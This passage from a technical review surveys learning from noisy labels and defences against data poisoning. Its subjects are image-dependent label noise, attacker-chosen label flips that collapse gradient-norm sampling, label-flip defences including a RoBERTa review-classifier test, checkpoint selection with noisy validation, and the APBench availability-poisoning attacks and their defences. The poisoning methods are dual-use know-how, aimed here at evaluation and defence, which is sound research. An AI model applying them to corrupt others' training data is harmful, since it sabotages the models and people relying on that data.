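| Weak networks | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Low contrast, severity 5 | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
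| Pixelation, severity 5 | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

Up to about 20% label noise, the source of the labels makes little difference. Near 50%, ordinary training does a few points worse when the labels come from damaged photographs than when they come from weak networks. Co-teaching does more than 20 points worse and ends up well below ordinary training. Increasing the severity of the damage can be enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods. With Gaussian image noise at severity 1, 21.5% of the labels are wrong and Co-teaching beats ordinary training by 4 points, but at severity 3 it trails by almost 16.

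The DivideMix results are weaker evidence. DivideMix trails ordinary training by 15 points even with 10.8% noise from weak networks, although it did far better in its original paper. The smaller training set or the settings may be reducing its performance.

### Why right and wrong labels stop separating by loss

Co-teaching and DivideMix rely on wrong labels having higher losses than right ones. In CILN, however, every label is the output of a trained network, so another network can learn the rule behind the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

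The wrong labels are also concentrated in a few classes. Gaussian noise at severity 3 raises the share of "frog" labels by 22 percentage points, to about 32%, and only 24% of the images with that label show frogs. A network that has learned only how common each label is would have a loss of −ln 0.32 ≈ 1.1 on an image labelled "frog" and about 2.6 on an image with any other label. A filter that keeps low-loss examples at this stage would therefore favour images labelled "frog", about three quarters of which are mislabelled. With the weak networks at 47.8% noise, the largest increase in any class's share is only 8 points.

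In Islam and colleagues' plots of the losses at the end of the warm-up and at the end of training, the peaks for right and wrong labels have merged, so DivideMix has no basis for dividing the data. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, had already warned that such methods can do considerably worse when errors depend on the image.

The strength of that dependence doesn't explain the failure, though. Islam and colleagues measure the dependence as the mean squared distance between each image's label probabilities and the average for its class. Symmetric and asymmetric noise score zero. Low contrast at severity 5 scores 0.140, slightly less than the weak networks at 0.152, yet Co-teaching copes with the weak networks and fails under low contrast.

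The plausibility of wrong labels on damaged photographs also can't be the whole explanation, because with Gaussian noise Co-teaching does equally badly on original and damaged photographs (44.9% and 44.7%). With low contrast, however, training on the damaged photographs halves its accuracy from 42.8% to 22.1%. The pile-up of labels is present in both cases and is probably the more general cause. Ambiguous originals don't explain the low accuracy, because Co-teaching still reaches only about 47% in these two settings when the dataset is limited to photographs that all four networks classified correctly before the damage.

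It is uncertain how far these failures apply to human annotation. At each noise level compared, CILN's label probabilities are closer than PL-IDN's to those of CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. But the ten settings closest to CIFAR-10H are all mild, and Co-teaching fails in severe ones. The classes that images are wrongly assigned to also depend on which four networks do the labelling. The results therefore apply most directly to datasets that a model has labelled from poor-quality images.

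### Flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker can choose which labels to change. In Horváth and colleagues' main attack, the attacker trains a small network on the clean data, finds the images with the largest gradient norm, and gives them random wrong labels. The attacker knows the training data but not the defender's networks.

They test this against importance sampling, which shows the network some examples more often than others and gives those examples a smaller weight each time to compensate. The usual version picks examples in proportion to their gradient norm. DR-IS can also work as a sampler, by favouring examples on which the three small networks disagree. A mislabelled example tends to rank as hard for all three, so DR-IS picks it less often.

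| Training on CIFAR-10 | Random flips, 10% | Chosen flips, 10% | Random flips, 25% | Chosen flips, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 86.6% | 77.7% | 74.9% |
| Gradient-norm sampling | 89.3% | 10.0% | 86.0% | 10.0% |
| DR-IS sampling | 90.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 84.5% |

Chosen flips cost ordinary training only one to three points more than random ones, but they destroy gradient-norm sampling. The share of visits that go to mislabelled examples is

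Q = ε · (r + ξ) / (1 + ξ),

where ε is here the share of wrong labels, r is the average score of the mislabelled examples divided by the average over all examples, and ξ = 0.1 is a constant that guarantees every example some visits. With 10% chosen flips, r is 7.8, so Q = 0.1 × 7.9 / 1.1 ≈ 0.72. A tenth of the dataset takes up almost three quarters of the training.

This explanation can't be complete, because 10% random flips also account for about 59% of the visits without causing the same harm. Accuracy was exactly 10.0% in every run, which suggests that training collapsed. Of three further runs with 25% chosen flips, two ended at chance and one reached 53.5%.

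A defence can also simulate an attacker during training. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) does this with a method called FLORAL, which trains a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on certain training examples, each with its own weight. In every round, the simulated attacker flips the labels of a random half of the examples with the largest weights, and the classifier takes one training step on the altered labels. Repeating this makes the boundary less dependent on any small group of labels.

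Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on IMDB film reviews after flipping the labels of the most influential training reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model reached 77.2% accuracy, and FLORAL, using RoBERTa's internal features, reached 86.4%. However, an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) on RoBERTa features reached 85.8%, so adversarial training added only about half a point. The gain was larger on Moon, an artificial set of 2,000 two-dimensional points, where FLORAL reached 76.8% with 25% of the labels flipped and the ordinary SVM reached 71.7%. LN-SVM, a defence that assumes every label flips independently with the same probability, did worse than the ordinary SVM, at 69.3%. These are two-class tasks, much simpler than CIFAR-10, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat FLORAL.

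### Why a few chosen flips can do more than many random ones

In a group of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs in an unusual pose, 40% symmetric noise leaves about 30 labelled "dog", and each wrong label appears only two or three times. "Dog" is still clearly the most common label in the group. An attacker who relabels all 50 as "cat" has changed 0.1% of the training set and left no correct label in the group, so a defence that judges a label by how well it fits similar images will accept the wrong ones. The attacker needs just over 2,500 flips, or 5% of the dataset, to make "cat" the most frequent label for dogs in general, whereas random noise can flip 20,000 labels and still leave the correct label the most frequent in every class.

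Such an attack may barely affect average accuracy. Misclassifying the dogs in that pose would lower it by about 0.1 points, so a test needs to report accuracy by class to reveal the damage. A few flips can lower the average sharply only when another factor is present, such as a defence whose rule amplifies their effect, as gradient-norm sampling does.

Tolerance of random flips sometimes carries over to chosen flips. In tests by Horváth and colleagues, DivideMix reached 84.8% against 25% chosen flips, slightly more than DR-IS sampling. Those flips were easy for DivideMix to find because a random wrong label on a hard image has a high loss. An attacker who knew the defender used DivideMix would instead relabel groups of similar images consistently, so that the wrong labels were easy to learn. Horváth and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the flips against the defender's networks.

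### The noise types that a suite needs

Human labels matter most for results that should carry over to real annotation errors. A suite needs one of the single-worker sets of CIFAR-10N, because real workers produced its error rate of about 18%, and the fine labels of CIFAR-100N, where some wrong labels outnumber the right ones. The "worst" set of CIFAR-10N is useful as a stress test. The suite should also keep symmetric noise at similar rates, since the difference between results on human and symmetric noise shows how much a method relies on errors being random.

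The suite should also include at least one CILN setting with a strong pile-up of labels, alongside a weak-network set with the same noise rate, to expose methods that depend on loss. The part-dependent generator is harder to justify as a stand-in for human error because its confusions are arbitrary. Anyone who uses it should publish the resulting class counts, because they became very uneven in the combined test. Deliberately chosen flips are needed only if an attacker could supply the labels.

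The suite also needs real labels from outside CIFAR. In Pickler and colleagues' tests, the margin of the averaged predictions was the best way to find errors on CIFAR-10N and on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs, it missed 35.1% of the errors, while a score based on the loss of the averaged predictions missed 33.1%.

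## Choosing the checkpoint and the settings without clean data

Because a network learns general patterns before it memorises wrong labels, its accuracy on clean images often rises and then falls during training on noisy data. Experimenters can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one full pass through the training data), and the accuracy they publish depends on which checkpoint they test. Someone who has only noisy data can't use clean labels to pick a checkpoint or tune settings such as the learning rate, but researchers often do. According to *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), researchers tuned the settings for many CIFAR-10 experiments on 10,000 clean examples.

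### Best, selected and last accuracy

LNMBench, the December 2025 benchmark in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, shows how much the choice of checkpoint matters. It compares ordinary training with ten label-noise methods on a 50-layer ResNet, with three runs each, and reports three accuracies for every method. The best accuracy is the highest test accuracy at any epoch. The last accuracy is the average test accuracy over the final five epochs. The selected accuracy is the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on held-out images with noisy labels. Only the best accuracy can't be obtained in practice, because finding it requires the test labels.

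On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, ordinary training with 50% symmetric noise reached a peak accuracy of 93.8% but ended at 52.3%. Selecting the epoch with noisy validation data gave 93.0%. The final accuracy of 52.3% is close to the share of correct labels, as expected if the network predicts the label of a similar training image. With 20% noise, ordinary training ended at 84.0%.

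The table shows eight of the eleven methods under 50% instance-dependent noise, and their ranks among all eleven. LNMBench draws the wrong labels from a trained network's predictions, excluding the true class, so they tend to be plausible mistakes.

| Method | Best | Selected | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 92.3% (1st) | 88.4% (3rd) | 82.4% (3rd) |
| Co-teaching | 91.9% (2nd) | 89.6% (2nd) | 86.5% (1st) |
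| CoDis | 91.8% (3rd) | 87.7% (4th) | 86.1% (2nd) |
| SCE | 90.4% (4th) | 90.4% (1st) | 56.2% (8th) |
| DISC | 86.8% (5th) | 84.1% (5th) | 82.1% (4th) |
| CDR | 81.7% (7th) | 81.7% (6th) | 59.1% (6th) |
| JoCoR | 81.3% (8th) | 71.1% (10th) | 54.5% (9th) |
| Ordinary training | 76.6% (10th) | 76.3% (8th) | 56.5% (7th) |

Averaged over all eleven methods, the selected accuracy is 3.7 points below the best, and the last accuracy is 17.3 points below it. The ranking also depends on the measure. SCE, which adds a reversed form of the cross-entropy to the usual loss, comes fourth, first or eighth. Its lead over Co-teaching in the middle column is too small to trust with three runs, but its 34-point fall by the end of training is clear.

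LNMBench ranks the methods by their accuracy at the end of training and concludes that regularisation methods such as SCE work only at low noise rates. But on PathMNIST at 50% noise, the problem with SCE is that training went on too long. Methods that filter out suspect labels lose less accuracy by the end of training because the filter keeps many wrong labels away from the network. Stopping early gives the other methods some of the same protection.

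Under 50% symmetric noise, DivideMix has the highest best accuracy (95.3%), but its selected accuracy is 90.2%, below the 93.0% of ordinary training. A few other entries are suspect. On blood-cell images, for instance, DivideMix has a best accuracy of 85.0% and a selected accuracy of 90.5%, which is impossible if both come from the same runs.

Memorising wrong labels doesn't always raise test error much. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes an experiment that added randomly labelled photographs of cats and dogs to a clean training set of the same two classes. All five architectures memorised the random labels completely, yet their test error stayed close to its lowest value, so early stopping would have helped little.

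### Why noisy labels can still rank checkpoints

Suppose a classifier has clean accuracy a on data with k classes, and the validation labels have symmetric noise at rate κ. When the classifier is right, it agrees with the recorded label if the label has not flipped, which has probability 1 − κ. When it is wrong, it agrees only if the label has flipped to the same wrong class, which has probability κ/(k − 1). Its expected accuracy on the noisy labels is therefore

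a(1 − κ) + (1 − a) · κ/(k − 1)
= κ/(k − 1) + a · (1 − κk/(k − 1)).

This is linear in a and increases with a as long as κ is below (k − 1)/k, or 0.9 with ten classes, so the checkpoint with the highest expected noisy accuracy also has the highest clean accuracy. For this to hold, the classifier's errors must be independent of the flips, so the validation images must be ones the network did not train on.

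With nine classes and κ = 0.5, a clean accuracy of 93.8% corresponds to a noisy accuracy of 47.3%, and a clean accuracy of 52.3% corresponds to 29.1%. A 42-point fall on clean labels therefore becomes an 18-point fall on noisy ones, which is easy to detect with PathMNIST's 10,004 validation images. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) applies this by stopping training when noisy validation accuracy begins to decline. Pickler and colleagues likewise tuned their classifiers on noisy validation data, because a clean set would require manual labelling.

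The line gets flatter as the noise grows. With ten classes and κ = 0.8, its slope is only 0.11, so a difference of nine points in clean accuracy shrinks to one point. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. For n validation examples, the probability that the measured noisy error is off by at least ε is at most

2 · exp(−2nε²).

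With 1,000 examples, the measurement is within about 4.3 points of the true value with 95% probability. Dividing by the slope gives an uncertainty in clean accuracy of about 39 points at κ = 0.8 and 5.5 points at κ = 0.2. This bound is pessimistic, and comparisons between checkpoints are more precise than it suggests because all checkpoints are evaluated on the same validation examples.

If κ exceeds (k − 1)/k, the line slopes downwards and noisy validation selects the worse checkpoint. This may have happened in LNMBench at 90% symmetric noise, since the limit for nine classes is 88.9%. The best checkpoint of CoDis, a relative of Co-teaching, reached 24.5% accuracy, but the selected one reached only 2.3%, far below the 11% expected from guessing. The benchmark's stated recipe allows a flip to return the true label, which would keep that label the most frequent one, so the result is easier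 to explain if every flip changed the label.

### When noisy validation misleads

Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for noise that depends only on the class. If each class's true label remains more likely than any single wrong label, the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. Their method uses noisy validation data to correct training labels and reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise.

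The theorem, however, is about the best possible classifier, and choosing a checkpoint means comparing imperfect ones. Suppose asymmetric noise relabels 40% of cats as dogs. One checkpoint classifies 90% of cats correctly and the rest as ships, so its accuracy on cats against the noisy labels is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. Another classifies 75% correctly and the rest as dogs, so its accuracy is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55%. The second checkpoint scores higher in noisy validation because many of its mistakes match the mistakes in the labels.

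The theorem's condition can also fail outright. For some classes in CIFAR-100N, the most frequent label is wrong. The lopsided instance-dependent noise in the combined test is a more extreme case. A network that always predicted the over-represented CIFAR-10 class would score about 55% on these noisy labels, while a perfect classifier would score about 40%.

If a defender holds out part of a poisoned training set for validation, the held-out images also carry the attacker's perturbations. With 60% symmetric label noise and class-wise patterns that follow the true classes, a network that recognises only the patterns scores 40% on these images, the same as one that recognises the objects. If the patterns follow the recorded labels instead, the network that recognises only the patterns scores 100%. Noisy validation can therefore be useless for choosing a checkpoint when label noise is combined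 with image perturbations, even if it is sound under label noise alone.

The LNMBench results on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, suggest that real label errors can also lead to a poor choice of checkpoint. Software extracted the training labels from radiology reports, and radiologists labelled the test images. With ordinary training, the best checkpoint has an accuracy of 43.1%, the last has 37.1% and the one selected on noisy validation data has 34.3%. The last checkpoint is also more accurate than the selected one for three of the ten label-noise methods.

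### Label Wave: stopping without validation data

Holding out images for validation also leaves fewer for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave that avoids this by watching the network's predictions on its own training images. After epoch t, it counts the images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch:

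PC_t = Σ_i 1[ŷ_i(t) ≠ ŷ_i(t − 1)].

The rule averages this count over the last few epochs to smooth out random fluctuations. It saves a checkpoint whenever this average reaches a new minimum, and stops once the average has failed to improve a set number of times.

While the network learns general patterns, its predictions stabilise and the count falls. When it starts fitting wrong labels, its predictions become less stable, even on many correctly labelled images, and the count rises. Much later, the count falls again as the network memorises individual labels. The rule therefore uses the first minimum instead of the lowest value overall.

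Yuan and colleagues compared Label Wave with hold-out validation on noisy labels, using five runs per setting. The table shows their results for ordinary training with 40% symmetric noise.

| How the epoch was chosen | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the training data held out | 77.4% | 43.7% |
| 20% held out | 78.9% | 46.0% |
| 10% held out | 79.9% | 48.4% |
| 5% held out | 80.3% | 49.7% |
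| Label Wave, nothing held out | 81.6% | 51.0% |
| Best epoch on the test set | 81.8% | 51.1% |

Label Wave also beat hold-out validation at every hold-out size, for six label-noise methods on both datasets. Much of this advantage probably comes from training on more data, since accuracy rises steadily as the held-out share shrinks. A fairer comparison would use held-out labels to find the stopping epoch and then retrain on all the images. Yuan and colleagues also compare the two rules on sets of equal size, from 250 to 16,000 images, and report that Label Wave selects checkpoints more precisely.

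Across tests with different networks, datasets and noise types, Label Wave's accuracy was less than one point below that of the best epoch. In two settings, its listed accuracy is higher than the best epoch's, so those pairs of numbers can't come from the same runs. The rule isn't meant for clean or nearly clean labels, or for training with strong regularisation, because the count may then never rise. Most of the experiments used a fixed learning rate. A schedule that lowers the rate would make predictions settle for reasons unrelated to the labels, which could hide the minimum.

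*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) includes a separate test on multilayer perceptrons (simple fully connected networks). Noisy validation and Label Wave both stayed within a few points of the best epoch, even at heavy noise. Stopping at the peak of a statistical complexity measure worked about as well up to 40% noise, but lost as much as 60 points beyond that. At 80% noise, the gap between noisy validation and the best epoch fell from 3.8 points with 500 validation examples to 0.8 points with the largest set. The test still used clean labels to choose among 16 versions of the rules that need no labels.

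### Tuning on labels from a crowd

A stopping rule doesn't help choose settings that have to be fixed before training. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) test whether noisy labels can guide that choice when several paid workers have labelled the data and the experimenter knows who gave which label. None of the 15 earlier studies they review had systematically tuned its methods in this way.

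They tested 13 methods on 35 datasets, made up of seven versions of each of five collections of music, images or text. For every method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and validating on a different fifth each time. They then trained the chosen combination five more times and tested it on clean labels. This required 35 × 13 × (50 × 5 + 5) = 116,025 training runs, which were feasible because the networks were small and the larger image and text models supplied fixed features.

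The simplest criterion compared predictions with the workers' majority vote. Others gave more weight to workers whom the method estimated to be reliable, or measured how well each worker's own answers could be predicted. An ensemble criterion ranked the 50 combinations by each of these measures and selected the one with the best average rank.

Tuning on true labels was the most reliable, but the noisy criteria came fairly close, and the ensemble was robust. Default settings consistently did badly. On one music dataset, where 72.5% of the individual labels were wrong, the method madl had an error of 59.9% with default settings. Tuning by majority vote reduced this to 47.4%, the same as tuning on true labels.

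Tuning also changed the ranking of the methods. On one set of news articles, madl rose from ninth with default settings to first after tuning on clean labels, while crowd-layer fell from first to fifth. Three methods did well under every criterion, and training on the plain majority vote was always the worst.

The defaults may look worse than they usually are, because Herde and colleagues took several of them from general-purpose software and these included no dropout or weight decay. The results also average over datasets with very different noise, so they don't show at what noise rate the noisy criteria stop working. Many of the datasets have several labels per item, so a vote can remove some of the errors. CIFAR-10 with artificial noise has only one label per image, which makes tuning harder.

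### A published tuning protocol

Few comparisons give enough detail to judge whether every method had the same chance to find good settings. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar, Akarsh J. and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its method, BARGE, corrects for unequal class sizes and limits the influence of any single label. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with 20% or 40% random wrong labels. Class sizes were very unequal, ranging from 49 to 4,950 training images on CIFAR-10. The main measure was balanced error, the average of the error rates of all classes.

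For each method, the table shows how many values the search covered under label noise and the average balanced error over the six settings.

| Method | Setting that the search varied | Values tried | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 1 | 73.6% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | None | 1 | 77.1% |
| Focal loss | Emphasis on hard examples | 4 | 74.5% |
| Class-balanced loss | Strength of class weighting | 4 | 73.8% |
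| LDAM | Size of the class margins | 4 | 73.6% |
| Logit adjustment | None; strength fixed at 1 | 1 | 72.3% |
| GCA | Shape of the loss | 6 | 81.7% |
| BARGE | Strength of two extra loss terms | 5 | 70.0% |

Akhtar and colleagues tuned BARGE with the random seeds 1001, 1002 and 1003, and ran the final comparison with 42, 1126 and 2025. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's initial weights. Using separate seeds keeps a lucky tuning run out of the final results. If runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, and a researcher tries five equally good settings once each and reports the best, the reported accuracy will be about 1.2 points too high on average. They don't state which seeds they used to tune the competing methods.

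Akhtar and colleagues put roughly equal effort into tuning BARGE and four of its rivals. They chose those rivals' settings separately for each experimental condition but gave BARGE a single value per dataset, which gave the rivals one advantage. They did not tune the strongest rival, logit adjustment. Its strength was fixed at 1, which is the theoretically correct value when the labels are clean, but label noise distorts the class counts that the method relies on. On CIFAR-10, 20% noise reduces the apparent ratio between the largest and smallest class sizes from 101 to 13, so another strength might well work better.

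BARGE has the lowest error in all six settings. In three of them, its lead is only 0.25 to 0.51 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs, and tuning logit adjustment could plausibly change the order. Its lead of 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise is harder to attribute to tuning.

GCA had the largest search but did worst, with an error of about 99% on Tiny-ImageNet, where guessing gives 99.5%. One of the values in its search turns it into a form of weighted cross-entropy, which had an error of 87% to 90% on the same data. GCA may have done badly despite its search because all the methods shared one learning rate, which nobody tuned. Trying the same number of values for each method doesn't guarantee equal treatment if the search leaves out the setting that matters most.

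The protocol also chooses the settings and the epoch using clean validation labels, on 500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. Repeating the selection with noisy validation labels would show how much of BARGE's lead remains when no clean labels are available.

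## APBench: defences against perturbations that spoil a whole training set

APBench, the standard test for availability poisoning, uses correct labels but slightly alters every training image, as an attacker would, whereas the label-noise tests mostly leave the photographs intact. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) created it because researchers had tested attacks and defences under such different conditions that their results were hard to compare. A journal version followed in 2024. APBench covers image compression and adversarial training, so it also provides an outside check on two of ERAT's rivals in the combined test.

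### Attacks, budgets and training

APBench tests each of nine attacks against eight defences and four ordinary forms of augmentation. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer ResNet, which reaches 94.32% accuracy on clean data. A few use CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) or a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Six of the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8/255. DC is called L2C in the combined test. EM is Huang and colleagues' method, used here with a separate perturbation for each image. REM strengthens EM with an adversarially trained stand-in network, which makes the perturbation harder to remove by adversarial training. HYPO and TAP are closely related to UHP and AP in the combined test. HYPO pushes each image towards its true class, and TAP pushes it towards a wrong one. NTGA replaces the stand-in network with a mathematical approximation of how networks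 train.

The other three attacks need no stand-in network. LSP adds random coloured blocks within an ℓ2 budget of 1.30. AR computes the noise at each pixel from the noise at neighbouring pixels, within an ℓ2 budget of 1.00. OPS changes one pixel per image, with no limit on the size of the change.

The training is less uniform than the budgets. Qin and colleagues describe 200 passes through the data for CIFAR-10, but in their settings they list 50 for training without a defence, 200 for JPEG compression and adversarial training, and 300 for UEraser-Max, their own defence. A run on one V100 processor takes up to 0.3 hours without a defence, 3.2 hours with UEraser-Max and 4.7 hours with adversarial training.

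### Why a network learns the perturbation

LSP gives each class its own faint pattern of blocks. A weighted sum of pixel values is enough to detect such a pattern, which is much easier than learning what a dog looks like. Once the network relies on the pattern, it has little reason to learn anything else. If p_y is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label y, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's score for y is

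p_y − 1.

At the start of training on ten classes, p_y is about 0.1 and the derivative has size 0.9. Once the pattern has raised p_y to 0.99, the size falls to 0.01, so the training signal for features such as fur and snouts is ninety times weaker.

According to Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, the shortcut explanation rests on the finding that the perturbations of all the attacks then examined were almost perfectly linearly separable, so a weighted sum could tell the classes apart from the perturbations alone. AR is an exception because its perturbations are not linearly separable, but convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, still pick them up easily. A shortcut therefore doesn't have to be linear, as long as the network can learn it more easily than it can learn the objects.

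If the network learns a pattern that predicts only the class, the images should remain useful for other purposes. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that EM perturbations did little harm to a network that learned several tasks at once, including semantic segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which region). They also observed that training on perturbed data first moves towards a good solution and then away from it.

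TAP causes the network to associate real features with the wrong classes, which would explain why its accuracy on clean images is 6.27%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

### How the defences disrupt the shortcut

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with one weighted average, usually 0.299 of red, 0.587 of green and 0.114 of blue. If a perturbation adds 8 steps of red and removes 4 of green, the average changes by only 0.04 steps. If it brightens all three colours by 8 steps, the average also rises by 8 steps. The defence therefore works only against perturbations that consist mainly of colour differences.

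JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. APBench uses a low quality setting (10 out of 100), at which the rounding removes many faint patterns. It also removes real detail, which limits the accuracy the defence can reach.

UEraser-Max makes five randomly altered copies of each image, with uneven changes in brightness and contrast and with shuffled colour channels. It trains on the copy with the highest loss:

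max over k = 1, …, 5 of loss( f_θ(T_k(x')), y ),

where T_k is the k-th random alteration. If the network relies on a shortcut, its loss is low wherever the shortcut is intact, so the copy with the highest loss tends to be the one in which the shortcut is most damaged. Adversarial training has the same structure but searches only among small perturbations. The alterations in UEraser can be far larger than any attacker's budget and still leave a recognisable dog.

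AVATAR uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. It adds noise to each training image, up to step 60 of 1,000, and then uses the model to remove it. The noise masks the perturbation, and the model restores what a natural image would probably contain. Qin and colleagues used a diffusion model that was already trained, probably on clean CIFAR-10 images. A defender with only poisoned data would lack that advantage.

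### Results on CIFAR-10

| Attack | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 15.19% | 85.55% | 83.57% | 92.17% | 82.10% | 76.85% |
| EM | 20.78% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 75.62% | 82.51% |
| REM | 17.47% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 82.42% | 77.46% |
| HYPO | 70.38% | 63.35% | 85.21% | 88.44% | 85.94% | 81.49% |
| NTGA | 22.76% | 70.41% | 68.72% | 86.78% | 86.22% | 69.70% |
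| TAP | 6.27% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 87.75% | 79.92% |
| LSP | 13.06% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 76.90% | 81.38% |
| AR | 11.74% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 90.12% | 88.60% | 81.15% |
| OPS | 14.69% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 66.16% | 14.95% |
| Average | 21.4% | 59.4% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 81.3% | 71.7% |

Greyscale conversion nearly undoes the EM and REM attacks but is almost useless against TAP. It does more harm than good against HYPO, a weak attack. JPEG compression works better than adversarial training against six of the nine attacks and takes about a fifth of the computing time.

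Adversarial training fails completely against OPS. It simulates an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 steps, too little to hide a pixel that differs from its surroundings by 100 or more. CutMix, an ordinary augmentation that pastes a patch of one image into another, works much better. It reaches 64.72%, probably because the patch sometimes covers the altered pixel.

These failures are hard to see in the averages. Adversarial training averages 71.7%, but eight of its nine results are between 69.7% and 82.5%, and the ninth, against OPS, is near guessing. The average also depends on which attacks are included. Without OPS it would be 78.8%, and with a second attack like OPS it would be about 66%. JPEG compression and AVATAR have almost the same average, but AVATAR is 17.5 points better against NTGA and 12.3 points worse against OPS.

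A defender who doesn't know the attack should care more about the worst result. The worst result is 78.0% for UEraser-Max, 68.7% for JPEG compression, 66.2% for AVATAR, 15.0% for adversarial training and 11.0% for greyscale conversion. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* makes the same argument from the attacker's side, and scores an attack by the highest accuracy any of the victim's training methods achieves.

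That paper also shows that a benchmark's results can depend heavily on which training methods it includes. SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, learns features without labels and needs labels only for a final linear classifier. With no other defence, it reached 86.1% to 90.6% against eight of APBench's nine attacks. Against OPS it reached 86.7%, better than any defence in the table. SimCLR probably does well because most of these shortcuts exploit labels, which it ignores while learning features. TAP still reduced it to 48.4%, and newer attacks target both supervised and contrastive learning.

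### An outside test of UEraser

UEraser-Max has the best average and worst-case results, but its inventors ran the benchmark and trained it the longest. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) provides an independent check, training UEraser and its own defence, GAA, on the same schedule of 200 passes. GAA searches for damaging alterations by following the gradient of a stand-in network's loss across up to 18 image operations.

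UEraser beat GAA on all six attacks tested, with accuracies between 83.88% and 90.21%. It scored about ten points lower against EM and nine points higher against TAP than it did in APBench, so its good overall performance is more consistent between the two tests than its scores on individual attacks. The order of its alterations also affected accuracy, with one ordering reaching only 69.24% against EM.

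GAA's main problem was that it specialised in the attack it learned from, which a test with only one attack would not have revealed. After learning its alterations on EM data, it reached 80.0% against EM but only 22.10% against AR and 54.95% against NTGA. Learning them on NTGA data instead raised the NTGA result to 85.88%.

### Larger budgets, other networks and other datasets

Qin and colleagues repeated four of the attacks with larger budgets: 16/255 for EM and REM, 1.74 for LSP and 1.50 for AR.

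| Attack | JPEG, standard | JPEG, larger | Adversarial training, standard | Adversarial training, larger | UEraser-Max, standard | UEraser-Max, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 80.72% | 55.96% | 82.51% | 77.82% | 93.61% | 88.09% |
| REM | 85.44% | 80.07% | 77.46% | 75.64% | 92.43% | 80.36% |
| LSP | 80.14% | 42.83% | 81.38% | 77.92% | 92.83% | 87.20% |
| AR | 84.75% | 78.24% | 81.15% | 70.14% | 90.12% | 68.42% |

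JPEG compression does better than adversarial training at the standard budgets but worse at the larger ones. Across these four attacks, its average accuracy falls from 82.8% to 64.3%, while that of adversarial training falls from 80.6% to 75.4%. The LSP result matters most because its larger budget of 1.74 is only the greatest ℓ2 length that an 8/255 perturbation can have on CIFAR-10. With the same maximum length as the other attacks, LSP cuts the accuracy of JPEG compression almost in half, so part of the defence's success against LSP in the main table comes from LSP's smaller budget there.

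Changing the network alone does not protect against EM, REM, LSP or AR. With four other networks, undefended accuracy against these attacks stayed between 11.8% and 21.5%. But the choice of network does affect how the defences rank. Against AR, UEraser-Max is slightly ahead of AVATAR on the 18-layer ResNet but 5 to 9 points behind it on the other four networks.

The dataset matters even more, and defences that work well on CIFAR-10 can do much worse on the larger photographs in the ImageNet subset. Greyscale conversion reaches 92.27% accuracy against REM on CIFAR-10, but only 19.59% on SVHN and 3.95% on the ImageNet subset. UEraser-Max reaches 44.07% against EM on the ImageNet subset, compared with 72.44% for ordinary training on clean images.

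### When only part of the data is perturbed

An attacker may not be able to perturb every image, since a defender may collect photographs from several sources. APBench varies the poisoned share from 20% to 80% and finds that partial poisoning greatly weakens the attacks. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2024) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven earlier attacks, six of them with a large perturbation budget of 25/255. When the attacker perturbed every image, accuracy was between 8.2% and 21.8%. With 80% perturbed, it was between 86.4% and 93.8%, close to the 94.1% for clean data.

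The shortcut explanation predicts this. A clean image carries no pattern, so the network cannot use the shortcut to fit it. The image's loss stays high, and the network keeps learning about the object from it. On CIFAR-10, a 20% clean share is 10,000 images, enough to train a good classifier.

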